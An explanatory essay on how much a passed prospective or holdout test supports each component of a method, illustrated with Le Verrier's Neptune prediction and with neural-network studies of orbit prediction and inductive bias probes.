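# What a Passed Prospective Test Does Not Certify About the Method Behind It

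## What a prospective test is and what passing it supports

A prospective test compares a prediction with an outcome that the predictor could not know when making the prediction. For example, Einstein's general theory of relativity implied that the sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts how expeditions to Brazil and the island of Principe measured the positions of stars during a 1919 eclipse and found results that supported the theory. Einstein could not have adjusted the theory to fit these measurements because nobody had taken them when he made the prediction.

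Passing such a test is good evidence that a method predicts outcomes of that kind. People often also take it as evidence that the reasoning behind the prediction holds up, that the explanation is right, or that the analyst prepared the data properly. They are sometimes justified, but sometimes a method predicts correctly even though one of those things is badly wrong. How much a passed test supports beyond predictive ability is an old problem in the philosophy of science. It is now also a practical problem, because someone has to decide how much of a research agent's work to believe when its prediction comes true. Research agents are AI systems that plan and carry out research steps, such as writing code and running experiments, with little human direction.

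### What hiding the outcome rules out

The withheld outcome is the result that the predictor has no access to. It may lie in the future, as the eclipse measurements did, or it may already be recorded. Machine-learning researchers mostly use recorded outcomes. They set aside part of their data, called the holdout, hide it from whoever builds the model, and test the finished model on it.

Researchers can run a holdout very strictly. *The norm, not the labels* (2026), a paper on neural networks that approximate a slow engineering calculation of stress, registered its test data and its procedure for judging claims on 18 October 2026 and ran the evaluation three days later. It dropped 34 of 720 unused three-dimensional problems because they also appeared in other recorded data sets. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification*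 (2026) froze its rankings of candidate models before using the holdout. It then scored each finalist on a preselected list once and did not let the scores alter the rankings.

These precautions guard against fitting a story to results one already has. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo illustrates the problem in *Severity* (Mayo, 2019) with a Texan who fires at the side of a barn, looks for places where the bullet holes cluster, and paints bull's-eyes around them. The holes would match the targets just as well if the Texan could not shoot. If he had to paint the targets before firing, he could not guarantee a match this way.

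The protection lasts only while the outcome stays hidden. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, imagine a scientist who secretly runs an experiment, adjusts a theory to the result, and then publicly predicts that result. To an audience this looks like a passed prospective test, but the scientist, like the Texan at his barn, set the target after seeing the result. A holdout is more exposed to this problem than the future is, because the answers already exist. Even an honest builder who scores ten versions of a model on the same holdout and keeps the best one has begun to fit the model to that holdout.

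### A rule for the parts of a method

Here, a method is everything someone does to reach a result, from framing the question and cleaning the data to modeling, inference and reporting. A component is a part of a method that can be sound or unsound by itself, such as a decision to exclude certain records or a stated explanation.

One pass can bear heavily on one component and not at all on another. The rule is that a pass supports a component only as far as the pass was less likely had that component been unsound. Probability theory gives this an exact form:

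posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the test that the component is sound, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a pass if the component is sound, divided by the probability of a pass if it is unsound.

In an invented case, a team uses pharmacy sales to predict next month's influenza admissions at a hospital. The team explains the link by supposing that people treat themselves at home for a week before they seek help. Before the result is known, a sceptical colleague gives a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, that the team matched sales to dates correctly. The team would pass with probability 0.9 if the dates are right and 0.3 if they are wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3. When the prediction comes true, the odds rise to 3 to 1, and the colleague's probability that the dates are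 right rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

The colleague also gave the explanation a probability of 0.5. The forecast didn't use the explanation, and sales would predict admissions just as well if something else linked them, such as a cold spell that drives up both. The probability of a pass is therefore 0.9 whether or not the explanation is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass leaves the colleague's probability for the explanation at 0.5.

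More passes of the same sort would not change that. For the dates, three passes would bring the odds to 27 to 1, or a probability of about 0.96, if the passes were independent. They rarely are, because an error that went undetected in March will probably go undetected in April too.

The ratio can fall below 1. Suppose the colleague starts with a probability of 0.5 that the admissions figures stayed hidden from the team. A forecast made without seeing the figures passes with probability 0.6, and one made after seeing them passes with probability 0.95. A pass then lowers the colleague's probability that the figures stayed hidden to about 0.39. The value of a pass depends on that secrecy, but a pass cannot establish it. That takes other evidence, such as records of who had access to the figures.

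For each flaw, someone has to estimate the probability that a method with that flaw would have passed anyway. The estimate depends on the rest of the method, since a later step can cancel an earlier error.

### Mayo's severity requirement

Mayo's account of evidence rests on a closely related idea. According to Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted it, had it been false. A test is therefore severe only with respect to a particular claim, a point that Mayo (2022), in *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing*, makes against critics who overlook it. In the hospital forecast, the same successful month tested the team's dates with some severity but its explanation with hardly any.

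Mayo would nonetheless reject the likelihood ratio as a measure of severity. One reason is that the ratio, as statisticians normally compute it, compares how well two hypotheses fit the data in hand, and an analyst can always find a hypothesis that fits better. Mayo quotes the statistician George Barnard, who observed that there is always the rival hypothesis that things had to turn out as they did. The other reason is that the ratio is the same whether or not the analyst searched the data for a good result.

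The rule for components avoids most of this because it takes as evidence that the whole procedure, including every attempt the analyst allowed, ended in a pass. Allowing more attempts makes an unsound component more likely to pass, which moves the ratio towards 1. The rule also compares "sound" with "unsound", so the analyst cannot pick a rival hypothesis to suit the data.

The two approaches still differ, because the odds formula gives a degree of belief, while Mayo wants to know how well someone has tested a claim. Mayo (2019), in *How My Book Begins*, points out that physicists thought the Higgs particle probable long before they came to regard it as well tested in about 2012. The two measures can also differ numerically. A test that sound components pass 9 per cent of the time and unsound ones 3 per cent of the time also moves belief from 0.5 to 0.75, although an unsound component would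 almost certainly have failed it. The two approaches agree on the point that matters most here, which is that a pass is no evidence for a component if it was just as likely with that component unsound.

### The case that a pass counts for the method

Maher (1988) uses a coin example in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* to make a strong argument that successful prediction deserves more credit than the rule gives it.

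A subject watches 99 coin tosses and writes down the results, which look random. The subject then reads back those results and predicts that the hundredth toss will be heads. In a second version, the subject predicts all 100 outcomes before the first toss. The first 99 tosses match the predictions exactly, and the prediction for the hundredth is heads. The people Maher consulted put the probability of heads on the hundredth toss at about 1/2 in the first version and close to 1 in the second.

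Both subjects assert the same thing, and the same 99 facts agree with it, but the agreement is different evidence about how each subject arrived at the list. To keep the mathematics simple, Maher assumes that a subject's method is either completely reliable or random. In the first version, the subject can read back known results, so agreement is certain on either assumption and the likelihood ratio is 1. In the second version, a reliable predictor would be certain to match all 99 tosses and a random guesser would match them with probability (1/2)^99, so the ratio is 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29. An observer who had put the chance of a reliable coin predictor at one in a million would now put the odds that the subject is reliable at more than 10^23 to 1.

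Maher gives a general proof that, under certain assumptions, a correct prediction raises the probability that the method is reliable by more than a fit to known data does, and that this in turn raises the probability of whatever else the method has produced, including the parts nobody has checked yet.

The argument assumes that the observer is unsure beforehand whether the method is reliable, and that the bare fact that someone predicted, or fitted known data, carries no information of its own. Maher describes an experimenter who violates the second assumption by tossing the coin in advance and running the reading-back version whenever the hundredth toss was heads. Use of that version is then itself evidence of heads, and the advantage of prediction can disappear. The argument also assumes a single predictor, because in a large enough group of guessers someone will get a long run right by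 chance.

Maher's historical example is Dmitri Mendeleev, who in 1871 left gaps in a table of 62 chemical elements and described three unknown elements that would fill them. Chemists were sceptical. When John Newlands had presented a similar scheme five years earlier, someone asked whether he had ever tried arranging the elements alphabetically. After chemists found gallium and later scandium, both matching Mendeleev's descriptions, confidence in the third prediction rose sharply. Two more elements added very little to the data from the original 62, so Maher concludes that the successes had changed chemists' opinion of looking for patterns as a way of doing chemistry. Historians still argue over how much weight chemists at the time gave to the predictions, and Douglas and Magnus note that some of Mendeleev's other predictions were wrong.

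### Prediction versus accommodation

Maher's paper belongs to a long dispute over whether a theory gains more support from predicting a fact than from accommodating it, which means being built to fit a fact already known. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell held that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by luck. John Stuart Mill thought that such successes impressed only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction imaginary. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other grounds for it, and that those grounds explain why prediction seems to add support.

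Most of the later debate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys it, is about the distinction between a strong view, that prediction is better in itself, and a weak view, that it is a symptom of something else that matters, such as a reliable method. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober offer a version of the weak view based on overfitting, which means matching the random noise in the data along with the real pattern. A theorist who predicted the data cannot have overfitted them.

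Marc Lange objects to Maher by changing the coin example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. The subject who watched the tosses and the subject who predicted them now seem about equally trustworthy on the hundredth. This is a good reply to the idea that prediction always adds support for a hypothesis. It is a weaker objection to the claim about methods, because the visible pattern makes the next toss easy for anyone to predict, while one subject's success in calling 99 tosses in advance still needs explaining.

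Accommodation can also be excellent evidence. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, recalls that within a day of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, nineteen callers had claimed responsibility. Nobody gave the calls much credit because they came after the news reports. Yet within a week investigators had used a mangled length of steel from the van to identify the man who had rented it. Their conclusion was strong even though they had built it to fit evidence they already had. For Mayo, the two cases differ in how easily each procedure could have gone wrong without anyone noticing.

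The rule for components needs only the weak view, which the philosopher Roger White calls uncontroversial. Hiding the outcome is valuable only to the extent that it makes it harder for an unsound method to pass.

### Credit for the whole and credit for the parts

Maher defines the reliability of a method as the probability that a hypothesis is true, given that the method produced it. Reliability is therefore a property of the method as a whole. Maher describes methods loosely, for example as "the subject's method of predicting coin tosses", and his proof does not depend on how they work internally. Suppose the subject who correctly predicted 99 tosses attributes the success to the phases of the moon, but a friend had rigged the coin and passed on the sequence. The 99 correct predictions are overwhelming evidence that some reliable method produced them, but no evidence that the moon's phases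 predict the tosses, since the rigged coin would have produced the same hits whatever the subject believed.

Bode's law, a numerical formula for the sizes of the planets' orbits, correctly predicted the distance of Uranus and the location of the asteroid belt, though no mechanism lay behind it. Astronomers then found Neptune far from where the formula put the next planet. According to Douglas and Magnus, this made the earlier successes look like flukes.

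Passing a test also supports a method only for the kind of target tested. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, trained a neural network to spot breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using tissue images from one Dutch hospital. The network passed a holdout test, scoring 0.98 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on slides from the same hospital that it had never seen. But each hospital prepares and stains its slides in its own way, and a network that relied on one hospital's preparation would have done just as well on that hospital's slides. The likelihood ratio for the component "the network has learned what tumours look like, whoever prepared the slide" was therefore close to 1.

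Pizzochero and Ratti then ran the network on 34,904 image patches from a second hospital, where such reliance should have lowered its score, and it scored 0.94. This pass is significant evidence because the test changed the target distribution, the population of cases from which its outcomes come. Even so, the network made most of its mistakes there on the images least like its training data.

A method can pass a test by predicting an outcome that is a poor substitute for the one of interest. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) discusses an algorithm that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wanted for flagging fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish, so the department used a substitute outcome, whether the claim contained an inaccuracy, which also covers honest mistakes. An algorithm could predict inaccuracies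 very well on any number of withheld cases, but its score would not show whether inaccuracy was a fair substitute for fraud.

Coston's remedy is a further test of that component. It checks whether an algorithm predicts its intended outcome better than it predicts something it should not track. In a university admissions example, the algorithm passed this test for gender, but the test could not establish the same for race.

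Philosophers have also tried to use predictive success alone to identify which part of a theory is true. Some defenders of scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least approximately true, argue that a successful prediction supports the particular part of the theory that generated it. Critics reply that some claims generated impressive predictions but later proved entirely false, including claims from Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the earth at the centre of the universe. Leconte draws a weaker conclusion, that predictive success shows that some part of a theory is true but not which part.

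## How Neptune was found with the wrong orbit

The prediction that led to Neptune's discovery can be judged part by part, because astronomers later measured most of the quantities it involved. In 1846 the French mathematician Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet should be, and observers in Berlin found it there on the day his letter arrived. He had its direction right to within about one degree, but its distance, its mass and the shape of its orbit were badly wrong.

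### The inference from Uranus

After William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, astronomers could not find a single orbit that fitted both the new observations and 17 older ones by people who had mistaken it for a star. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) describes how the error in the predicted position grew towards 1800, levelled off, almost vanished around 1830 and was larger than ever by the 1840s. Even then it was only 50 to 100 arcseconds, less than a thirtieth of a degree.

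People proposed several explanations for why Uranus departed from its predicted orbit. Poor old observations could not fully explain it, because the modern ones soon departed from the tables too. A comet striking Uranus would not explain why the orbit kept changing. Neither a large moon nor a resisting medium fit the data, which covered more than a century. Gravity might have worked differently so far from the sun, but Le Verrier never doubted Newton's law. In June 1846 he went through the candidates and concluded, in a passage quoted in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017), that the only hypothesis left was a body acting continuously on Uranus and changing its motion very slowly.

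The usual calculation starts with a known planet and works out its effect on a neighbour. Le Verrier, and independently the Cambridge mathematician John Couch Adams, had to work backwards from the effect to the planet. They needed a distance to start from, and they took it from Bode's law, also called the Titius-Bode rule:

a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

Here a is a planet's mean distance from the sun in astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the earth's mean distance, and n is 0 for Venus and goes up by one with each planet after it. For Uranus n is 6 and the rule gives 19.6 AU, close to the true 19.2. According to *John Couch Adams* (2020), people began to call the pattern a law only after such successes. For the next planet n is 7 and the rule gives 38.8 AU. Both men began with a distance of roughly 38 AU for the new planet, about twice that of Uranus, and later reduced it a little.

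Le Verrier presented his final prediction on 31 August and, according to MacTutor's *Mathematical discovery of planets*, wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory on 18 September. Galle received the letter on 23 September and began looking that night. He first looked for a planet's visible disc, without success. His colleague Heinrich d'Arrest then suggested comparing the sky with a new star chart, and they soon found a star that was not on the chart. By the next night the star had moved. Le Verrier had predicted a longitude, or angle around the sun, of 325°58′, and the planet was at 326°57′.

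Adams's prediction is harder to credit as a prospective test. A note he supposedly left at the Greenwich observatory in October 1845 puts the planet less than two degrees from its true place. But the date on the note is vague and in different handwriting from the rest, and Adams published none of his calculations until after the discovery. Krajnović adds that Adams's other predictions were significantly worse and varied by some 20 degrees, which misdirected a search at Cambridge. The astronomer there, James Challis, recorded Neptune twice in August 1846 without recognising it.

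The table compares the two predicted orbits with the real one, using figures from Krajnović. Eccentricity measures how far an orbit departs from a circle, which has an eccentricity of 0.

| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from the sun (AU) | 36.15 | 37.25 | 30.11 |
| Eccentricity | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
| Time to orbit the sun (years) | 217 | 227 | 165 |
| Mass (sun = 1) | 0.00011 | 0.00015 | 0.00005 |

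Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *The Uranus Puzzle* puts the mass of Le Verrier's planet at 35.7 earths, about twice Neptune's.

### Why the direction came out right

Outer planets move more slowly than inner ones, so every 170 years or so Uranus catches up with Neptune and passes it. Neptune's gravity pulls Uranus forward as it approaches and holds it back after it passes. The pull reverses at conjunction, when both planets lie in the same direction from the sun. This happened in 1822. Astronomers knew where Uranus was that year, so anyone who could work out the date of the conjunction also knew the direction of the unseen planet at that time, whatever its distance or mass.

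The mathematician John Littlewood showed in *Littlewood's Miscellany* how little else was needed to find the planet. He picked a trial date and combined the errors in Uranus's position at equal intervals before and after it. If the date is right, the unseen planet's effects on the two sides cancel out, and a ratio calculated from what remains should stay constant however wide the interval. With 1813 as the trial date, the ratio rose from 3 to 24 as he widened the interval from 6 years to 21. With a date in mid-1822, it stayed between about 54 and 58. The calculation took him an hour or so with a slide rule. He noted that the method "ostentatiously says nothing at all about the mass or distance of Neptune".

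The observations contained much less information about those two quantities. One reason is that a heavy planet far away can pull on Uranus about as hard as a lighter one nearby. Another is that nobody knew what orbit Uranus would have followed without Neptune, which had already affected the positions astronomers used to calculate that orbit. Krajnović reports a 1990 analysis by Lai and colleagues, which found that Neptune's pull alone would displace Uranus by almost 550 arcseconds. A small change in the assumed orbit of Uranus produces an effect of about 500 arcseconds, and in the early 1800s the two effects nearly cancelled, leaving Le Verrier and Adams only the small remainder to work with.

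They still had to calculate how far the planet had moved between 1822 and 1846. The wrong distance should have caused an error here, because a more distant planet moves more slowly. Neptune travelled about 53 degrees in that time. A planet on a circular orbit the size of Le Verrier's would have travelled only about 40, so the prediction would have been off by about 13 degrees.

But his calculation had given the orbit a large eccentricity, with the closest approach to the sun not long after the conjunction. This brought the imaginary planet in to about 33 AU around the time of the conjunction and sped it up, since a planet on an elongated orbit moves fastest when it is closest to the sun. Its excessive mass also offset its excessive distance, keeping the pull on Uranus about right.

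These errors could offset one another for only a few decades. In The Christian Examiner's *Review of Herschel's Outlines of Astronomy* (1849), the American astronomer Benjamin Gould compared the real planet with the predicted ones over two centuries. These are some of his figures for Le Verrier's:

| Year | Neptune's longitude | Le Verrier's planet | Neptune's distance (AU) | Le Verrier's planet (AU) |
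|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1680 | 320.0° | 50.7° | 30.0 | 38.3 |
| 1780 | 181.8° | 195.1° | 30.2 | 35.7 |
| 1820 | 268.5° | 270.9° | 30.2 | 32.6 |
| 1840 | 312.0° | 312.0° | 30.0 | 32.6 |
| 1880 | 41.1° | 25.8° | 29.8 | 36.5 |

An astronomer who used Le Verrier's orbit to look for Neptune in 1880 would have pointed the telescope 15 degrees away from the planet. In 1680, the error would have been 91 degrees.

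### Was it a happy accident?

Astronomers learned within months that the predicted orbit was wrong. Adams and Challis used the first few weeks of observations to calculate a distance of about 30 AU. In Washington, Sears Cook Walker then found that a French astronomer had recorded Neptune as a star in May 1795. With positions more than 50 years apart, Walker could calculate a proper orbit, which was almost circular.

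Benjamin Peirce, a Harvard mathematician, checked Walker's result and told the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in 1847 that Neptune was not the planet the calculations had pointed to. He said that "its discovery by Galle must be regarded as a happy accident" (quoted in Kent, 2011, *The curious aftermath of Neptune's discovery*).

Peirce had serious reasons. Le Verrier had considered only a limited range of distances, and Neptune's orbit lay outside it. The planet he predicted also had a period close to two and a half times that of Uranus. When two periods form a simple ratio, small pulls can build up over many orbits, and Le Verrier had not allowed for that. The real Neptune takes almost exactly twice as long as Uranus to orbit the Sun, which produces a different pattern of disturbance. Peirce at first doubted that Neptune could be the cause of Uranus's disturbances. He changed his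 mind after calculating Neptune's mass from the motion of its moon Triton.

Many astronomers were outraged. The German mathematician Carl Jacobi called the charge a "monstrous assertion", and Adams thought it rested on a poor understanding of how planets disturb each other. John Herschel, the son of Uranus's discoverer, replied that the task had been to find out where to look, and that anyone could measure the orbit properly once the planet was found. Gould objected in The Christian Examiner that Le Verrier and Adams had claimed more. They had set out to find the planet's true orbit and mass, which would have given its position at any date.

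The discovery was not an accident, though Gould is right about what they claimed. The direction followed from the date of the conjunction, which the observations determined well. According to Kent, Peirce himself accepted that Le Verrier had solved the practical problem of where astronomers should look. The timing did involve some luck, since the method needed observations from well before and well after the conjunction, and astronomers had both for the conjunction of 1822.

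Pluto's discovery is a better example of an accident. Astronomers found it in 1930 near a position that others had calculated from small discrepancies in the motions of Uranus and Neptune. Littlewood calls this "a complete fluke", because Pluto has far too little mass to have caused the discrepancies. The University of Rochester's *Gravitational Perturbations* says the supposed discrepancies were probably measurement errors.

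### What the discovery was evidence for

The likelihood-ratio rule compares how probable a pass is if a component is sound with how probable it is if the component is unsound. It gives very different results for different parts of Le Verrier's work.

A sceptic might have accepted that there was an undiscovered planet in roughly the same plane as the others, but thought Le Verrier's longitude was no better than a guess. A guess would have a 2 in 360, or 1 in 180, chance of coming within one degree of the planet. In June Le Verrier had put his uncertainty at about 10 degrees, and a prediction of that accuracy has perhaps a 1 in 10 chance of coming within one degree. A result that close was therefore about 18 times as likely if Le Verrier's prediction was as accurate as he claimed as it was if he was guessing. The ratio would be much higher for someone who doubted that there was a planet to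 find, since astronomers had discovered only one major planet in recorded history.

A calculation that started from the right distance would have led Galle to Neptune, but so did one that started from the wrong distance, because the other quantities compensated for the error. Finding the planet was therefore about as likely with either distance, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1. The discovery supported neither the assumed distance nor the Titius-Bode rule that supplied it.

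For the eccentricity, the ratio was below 1. With the distance wrong, a correct, nearly circular orbit would have thrown the prediction off by those 13 degrees. Correcting only the eccentricity in August 1846 would have made Galle's search harder.

The agreement between Le Verrier and Adams is also weak evidence that they had the distance right. They worked separately but used the same observations, the same theory of disturbances and the same starting rule, so they were likely to make the same mistake.

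### Vulcan

Le Verrier then returned to a problem with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves slowly around the sun, slightly faster than the pull of the known planets can explain. He reasoned much as he had with Uranus and proposed that a planet, or a belt of smaller bodies, was circling inside Mercury's orbit. In 1859 Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, reported seeing a small dark object cross the face of the sun. Le Verrier went to question him and was convinced. Astronomers searched for the proposed planet, named Vulcan, for decades without confirming that it existed.

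The planet proposed to explain Mercury's motion does not exist. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for that motion without it. Inferring an unseen mass from an unexplained motion had worked for Uranus because Newton's law was accurate enough there. The law is slightly wrong close to the sun, where gravity is stronger, and the error shows up in Mercury's orbit.

The discovery of Neptune was good evidence for Newton's law in the weak gravity of the outer solar system, but it could not have shown Le Verrier that the law was inexact near Mercury. At Neptune's distance from the Sun, the difference between Newton's theory and Einstein's is far too small to have affected the search, so Galle would have found the planet in the same place even if Newton's law had held exactly near Mercury.

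## A neural network that predicts orbits without a law of gravity

In the early seventeenth century, before anyone had a law of gravity, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions by describing their orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity, which also let him explain things other than orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns such a law.

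They simulated the planets themselves, so they knew the true law and could check. Scientists are already using similar networks where nobody knows the truth, for example to predict the properties of chemical compounds that have never existed, according to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*

### Training and testing the network

Vafa and colleagues generated 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They listed the positions of the star and planets weekly in half of the systems and every six months in the other half. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that each position became a pair of symbols, or tokens, like words in a text. The training data came to 20 billion tokens and contained no masses, speeds or forces.

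The network was a transformer, the type used in today's language models, with 109 million adjustable numbers. It learned by predicting the next token. On systems that were not in its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true values.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a planet moves little between observations and even a crude guess comes close. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared the transformer with guessing that the planet stays where it is and with guessing its average position. One step ahead, the transformer's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the first guess's and about 4 million times smaller than the second's. At the longest range they tested, where the transformer had to build on its own earlier predictions, its error was still about 1,000 times smaller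 than the first guess's.

The network passed a demanding holdout test, but the pass is hardly any evidence that it had learned Newton's law. The simulated planets do not attract one another, so each follows a perfect ellipse, and a program that only continued ellipses would pass as easily as one that calculated forces. The likelihood ratio for "the network uses Newton's law" is therefore close to 1. Le Verrier found Neptune from the pull of one planet on another, which the training data did not include.

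### The inductive bias probe

Finding out what the network had learned took a different test. A limited set of examples never settles what to predict for a new case, and a learner's inductive bias is the way it tends to fill the gap. A physicist who sees a few measurements of an unfamiliar quantity in a solar system will try to relate them to masses, distances and speeds. The inductive bias probe checks whether a network does something similar:

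1. Choose a theory and write down its state, meaning the facts that determine what happens next if the theory is true. For an orbit under Newton's laws, these are the relative position, the relative velocity and the masses.
2. Make up many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state. For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples, and each dataset's output was a different weighted sum of the parts of the state.
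3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset, which means training it a little further on the new task.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs and record their predictions.
5. Do the same with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state directly, and compare the two sets of predictions.

Many different functions of the state can fit 100 examples, so step 4 has no single right answer. A copy should still make similar predictions for two inputs with nearly the same state, whatever dataset it learned from, and its predictions should often differ when the states are very different.

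This is easiest to see in a puzzle that Vafa and colleagues also used. An agent starts at the first of five positions on a line and can move right, move left or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at the second position, so they have the same state. The experimenters label each position 0 or 1 at random, give a copy of the network some labelled sequences, and have it predict the labels of others. Two scores summarise the results:

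R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = P( m(x) ≠ m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

Here x and x′ are two inputs, φ(x) is the state that x leads to, and m(x) is a fine-tuned copy's prediction. R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is the probability that two inputs with the same state get the same prediction. D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is the probability that two inputs with different states get different predictions. Both scores are needed because a network that always predicted 1 would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero.

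Because the labels are random, two positions have different labels only half the time, so even a perfect learner would have a raw D-IB of 0.5. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect. On the five-position puzzle, the move the transformer rated most likely was always legal, but the model scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it.

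### What the probe found

The orbit network also did badly. Its fine-tuned copies often gave nearly the same prediction for two orbits with very different states, and clearly different predictions for two with almost the same state.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each of the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points and having it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, even though the force on a planet always points towards the sun and grows as the planet gets closer. An oracle that predicted each force from only the two labelled points with the most similar states did well, so the labels held enough information for a learner with the right state.

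In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five separate samples of its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found these formulas instead:

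| Sample | Fitted formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance at all. The formulas' odd shapes partly reflect the search, which could use only addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals. The search will also fit a formula even to noise, so it would be a mistake to read these formulas as laws that the network follows. But the same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions all five times, so the problem was in the network's predictions. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used different rules of thumb for different tasks.

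The researchers also tested three large language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. The prompt described a planet orbiting the sun but did not identify the numbers as forces. Within one system the force depends only on distance, so a model that recognised the pattern could have worked out the one missing constant from any of the ten given values. Most of the predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and the models are now old, so it is weak evidence about language models in general. But it shows that a model can have read a great deal about Newton's law and still not apply it to numbers that aren't identified as forces.

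The results for the board game Othello suggest what a network may learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the move lists of 20 million games. The transformer's preferred next move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time, which seems to require keeping track of the board. But on small tasks where the state was the board, it scored only 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same tasks.

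The trained transformer was worse at telling two different boards apart when both allowed the same next moves. Its score for distinguishing state was 0.46 on those pairs and 0.63 on pairs with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned another network to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. It had been trained to predict moves and had learned about as much of the board as that required.

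The Othello training still helped with a new task, judging which colour had more pieces on the board. The trained transformer was right 96 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for one that started from scratch. The network had learned something about the board that carried over, even though the probe found little sign of the board as a whole.

### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit network failed because of specific design choices, and that changing three of them gives a different result.

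The first is the division of space into bins. An untrained network treats neighbouring bins as no more related than distant ones, so it has to learn from data which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa's team had released and found that it had learned this only roughly. When they reconstructed a circular orbit from its internal representation of the bins, the circle broke up into four blurred clusters. A network that represents positions this poorly cannot work out distances reliably, let alone forces. Giving it the coordinates as ordinary numbers removes the problem.

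Vafa and colleagues had tried ordinary numbers and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the poorer results with ordinary numbers to small errors that build up when a network uses its own predictions as input, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. As their second change, they added small random errors to the past positions during training, so the network learned to correct for them. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers worked better than bins at every training set size they tried.

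The third change was to the context length, the number of past positions the network can use. Newton's laws need only two, because over a short time step

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

and the acceleration depends on where the planet is now. Fitting an ellipse works better with a long stretch of the orbit. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and examined them with linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of a network's internal activity matches some quantity. The table gives the best R² for the force on the planet and for the measurements that define its ellipse.

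| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Both networks predict orbits well, but the one with 100 positions predicts them better, because a long record makes the ellipse less sensitive to noise. Someone who chose between them by forecasting accuracy would pick the network that represents force less precisely.

The contrast between the networks is one of degree, since each contains a fair amount of information about both quantities. The contrast also comes from an easier problem than the original. All of Liu's planets orbit a star of the same mass, so two positions are enough to determine the next. In Vafa's data, the star's mass varied and was not among the inputs, so a network would need a longer record to infer the mass.

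Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blame the fine-tuning instead. They repeated the orbit experiment and applied a linear probe to the network before any fine-tuning. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's readings had a 0.91 correlation with the true force. After they fine-tuned the whole network, the correlation was 0.05. They found that fine-tuning had weakened the network's representation of speed and distance, and they suggest that the fine-tuning data were too narrow, since every star in them had the same mass. The 0.91 is probably a little high, because they chose which layer to probe by its score on those same test sets, but that cannot explain so large a drop.

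Poor force predictions after fine-tuning therefore do not show that the original network lacked information about force. But Vafa and colleagues point out that if a researcher can extract several different quantities from a network with a linear probe, the probe does not show which of them the network uses. A network can contain information about force without applying it to a new task, and whether it will apply that information matters more to a scientist who wants to use the network on a new problem.

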